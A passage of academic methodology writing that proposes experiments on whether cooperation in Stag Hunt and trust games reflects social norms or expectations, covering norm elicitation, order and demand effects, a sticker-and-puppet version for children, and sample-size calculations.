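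In the combined experiment, separate raters would judge how appropriate it is to hunt stag or hare at each stated chance. If they found hare acceptable at 5 percent but inappropriate at 95 percent, the norm would be conditional. If they found it inappropriate at both, the norm would be unconditional. If they found hare acceptable throughout, there would be no shared norm of hunting stag, and a player who still thought hunting stag was a duty would be following a personal norm. The experimenters should also ask people for their own opinions to detect such personal norms, with no reward for matching anyone else.

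Krupka and Weber estimate that people in dictator games give up about $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately. If a conditional norm were worth that much in a Stag Hunt with payoffs in dollars, it would lower the threshold from two thirds to one half. The effect could well be smaller, since people may disapprove of hunting hare less than of keeping all the money in a dictator game.

### Stated odds and real expectations

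The most serious weakness of the combined design is that it tells players the odds instead of letting them form their own expectations. Outside the laboratory, trust usually depends on a person's own judgment of somebody else.

Evans and Krueger's other experiment suggests that people's expectations affect their decisions more when they are prompted to consider them first. It had 244 participants in three groups, who each made 24 trust decisions. One group estimated the chance of a return only after making all its decisions, another estimated it before each decision, and the third learned the chance from the experimenters. Each group trusted in about 55 percent of its decisions. But an extra percentage point in the expected chance of a return raised the odds of trusting by 0.8 percent in the first group, 6.3 percent in the second and 13.5 percent in the third. The participants earned 60 cents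 whatever they chose, so people with money at stake might have thought harder about their expectations without prompting.

Telling players the odds draws their attention to expectations, which may therefore be part of the reason cooperation appears to depend strongly on them. To check for this, the experimenters need another group that hears neither the odds nor anything about approval. Half of this group would estimate the partner's chance of cooperating before choosing and half afterwards, with a reward for accuracy. If people who estimated about 55 percent hunted stag as often as those who heard 55 percent, stated odds would look like a fair substitute for players' own estimates. The comparison is imperfect because people who are optimistic about strangers may differ from pessimists in other ways, such as generosity.

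Asking each player what she would do at all seven chances would reveal her personal threshold, but such questions can change how much people cooperate. In *Norm shifts under the strategy method* (Columbus and Böhm, 2021), 1,088 German participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each could transfer up to €10 to a partner, who received double. They transferred an average of €5.94 when they did not know what the partner would do. They also said how much they would transfer in response to each possible amount from the partner, and their answers for the amount they expected averaged only €4.72.

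In a second study, Columbus and Böhm used Krupka and Weber's method to find out why. Raters thought it most appropriate to give half when the partner's transfer was unknown, but to match the transfer when it was known. Considering each possible transfer in turn had apparently brought a different norm to mind. In the combined experiment, each player should therefore be told only one chance, even though this means comparing different people. A smaller group could answer for all seven chances, to measure how much asking about all of them changes the answers.

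### Approval, order and demand

A player who hears that most people think hunting stag is right may become more confident that her partner will hunt it. She would then cooperate more because of trust, and the experimenters would mistake this for the effect of a norm. The design reduces this risk because her partner chooses before she receives the information. The experimenters should tell her this, and afterwards ask how likely she thought her partner was to hunt stag. If the answers differ between the two approval groups, stating the chance did not keep expectations fixed.

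The stated chance could also affect the norm. A player who hears that 95 percent of people hunted stag may conclude that everybody is supposed to, and feel worse about hunting hare. So the raters need to judge the choices separately at each stated chance.

If the same person plays all three tasks, their order can affect that person's choices. Ockenfels and Schier (2020), in *Games as frames*, propose that a Stag Hunt, where players' interests align, puts them in a different frame of mind from a trust game, where their interests conflict, and that this affects later choices. Experimenters should use all six task orders equally often. They should also analyse each person's first decision separately, because no earlier task could have influenced it.

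Levati, Miettinen and Rai (2010), in *Context and Interpretation in Laboratory Experiments*, suggest another solution, which is to explain all the games to everyone but have each person play only one. Players then understand how the games differ, as the experimenter does, without having already played another one. But nobody can then compare a person's choice in the Stag Hunt with the same person's choice in the lottery.

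Players may also try to do what they think the experimenters want. This is a particular risk with the approval information, since someone who has just read that hunting stag is right can easily guess why she was told. Neutral names for the options would help, as would anonymous payment, like Fetchenhauer and Dunning's system of code numbers and envelopes. To estimate the size of the problem, the experimenters could tell a separate group outright that they expect people to hunt stag. If this raised stag hunting by only three percentage points, a subtler hint would be unlikely to explain a 15-point effect of the approval information.

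### A version for children

Children could play for three stickers, two stickers or none, as in the faith game. All the stickers should be alike, so that three are clearly better than two. A spinner with ten equal slices, one, six or nine of them green, would show the odds. In the lottery, green wins three stickers. In the Stag Hunt and the trust game, each slice has a picture of a child who played earlier, and green marks those who cooperated. The spinner picks the partner, so all three tasks look nearly the same.

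Six green slices out of ten are useful for detecting a conditional norm, because a child who cares only about her own stickers would need odds slightly above 60 percent to cooperate. One green slice tests for an unconditional duty to cooperate, and nine test whether a child will cooperate when it is almost safe.

Before playing, each child should say what she will get if the spinner stops on green and if it stops on grey. In Grueneisen and colleagues' experiment, 28 percent of six- and seven-year-olds got a similar question wrong at first. The child should also play a practice lottery with an all-green spinner and one with an all-grey spinner. The experimenters should not exclude a child for hunting stag when every partner on the spinner is grey, because she may understand the game and still think she ought to do her part.

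Experimenters could measure norms by watching whether children protest when somebody breaks one in a game the children aren't playing. Siposova and colleagues recorded complaints from children whose own partner had let them down, so the complaints may partly reflect disappointment. A child who watches two puppets play has no stickers at stake, so if she tells a puppet "you have to help" or "you shouldn't do that", she seems to be applying a rule to someone else.

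The puppets would act out three scenes:

- One puppet hunts hare while its partner hunts stag.
- Both puppets hunt hare.
- A puppet playing alone refuses a lottery that it would almost certainly win.

If a child protests only at the first scene, her norm is conditional. If she protests at the first two, she may think everyone should hunt stag regardless. If she also protests at the third, she is probably correcting foolish play, and her other protests are poor evidence of a moral norm. The experimenters should record her exact words, since "that's silly" and "that's not fair" express different objections. They should not train children beforehand to protest, and each child should make her own choices before watching the puppets.

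Very young children may need a simpler measure of trust. Pesch and Koenig (2018), in *Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions*, had an adult offer three- and four-year-olds one marshmallow immediately or two if they waited for her to come back. Seventy-two percent of children waited the full 15 minutes if she had earlier brought them the good art supplies she had promised, compared with 40 percent if she had come back without them and 28 percent if she had announced that she was keeping the best supplies for herself. Her behaviour did not affect whether children believed her about where an object was hidden. An experimenter who wants to know whether a child trusts someone to keep a promise should therefore test that directly.

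### How many people it would take

Researchers usually plan for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. This means that a real effect of the expected size has an 80 percent chance of producing a significant result, while a nonexistent effect has a 5 percent chance of producing one. If the two groups cooperate at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is approximately

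*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Cooperation rates | Gap in percentage points | People per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | 10 | 385 |
| 50% and 65% | 15 | 167 |
| 50% and 70% | 20 | 91 |
| 50% and 80% | 30 | 36 |
| 50% and 85% | 35 | 25 |

An experiment with about 24 people per group can reliably detect only gaps of around 35 percentage points or more. Wyman and colleagues had 23 children per group in the tube game, and the gap in their first test round was 35 points. Pesch and Koenig had 25 per group and found gaps of 32 and 44 points. Experiments of this size would usually miss a norm that changed the choices of one child in seven.

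Comparing each person's choices in different tasks requires fewer people than comparing two separate groups. Suppose stag hunting is 15 percentage points more common than gambling at the same odds. Detecting that difference with separate groups would take 334 people in total. If everyone does both tasks, about 85 people are enough when 20 percent hunt stag but refuse the lottery and 5 percent do the reverse. If those figures are 30 and 15 percent, it takes about 155.

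The effects of approval and reporting still require separate groups. Only three stated chances (5, 55 and 70 percent) combined with the four combinations of approval and privacy make 12 groups, or 2,004 people at 167 each. The experimenters would need larger groups to test whether approval matters more in public than in private. Detecting a 15-point difference between those two effects at one stated chance would take about 350 people in each of four groups.

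Experimenters should also decide in advance which comparisons matter most. Running 12 independent tests at the 5 percent level gives a 46 percent chance of at least one false positive if none of the motives has any effect. A null result, in turn, doesn't rule out a real difference. If exactly half the people in each of two groups of 167 hunted stag, the data would still be compatible with a true difference of up to about 11 percentage points in either direction.

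Such numbers are hard to reach with children in a laboratory, although the Austrian kindergarten study used tablets to test 929 children. A smaller study could test one question, such as whether children hunt stag more often at 60 percent after hearing that other children think it is right. Detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent would take 334 children. A study of protest might need only about 35 children per group if the difference were as large as the 30-point gap in complaints in Siposova and colleagues' second study.
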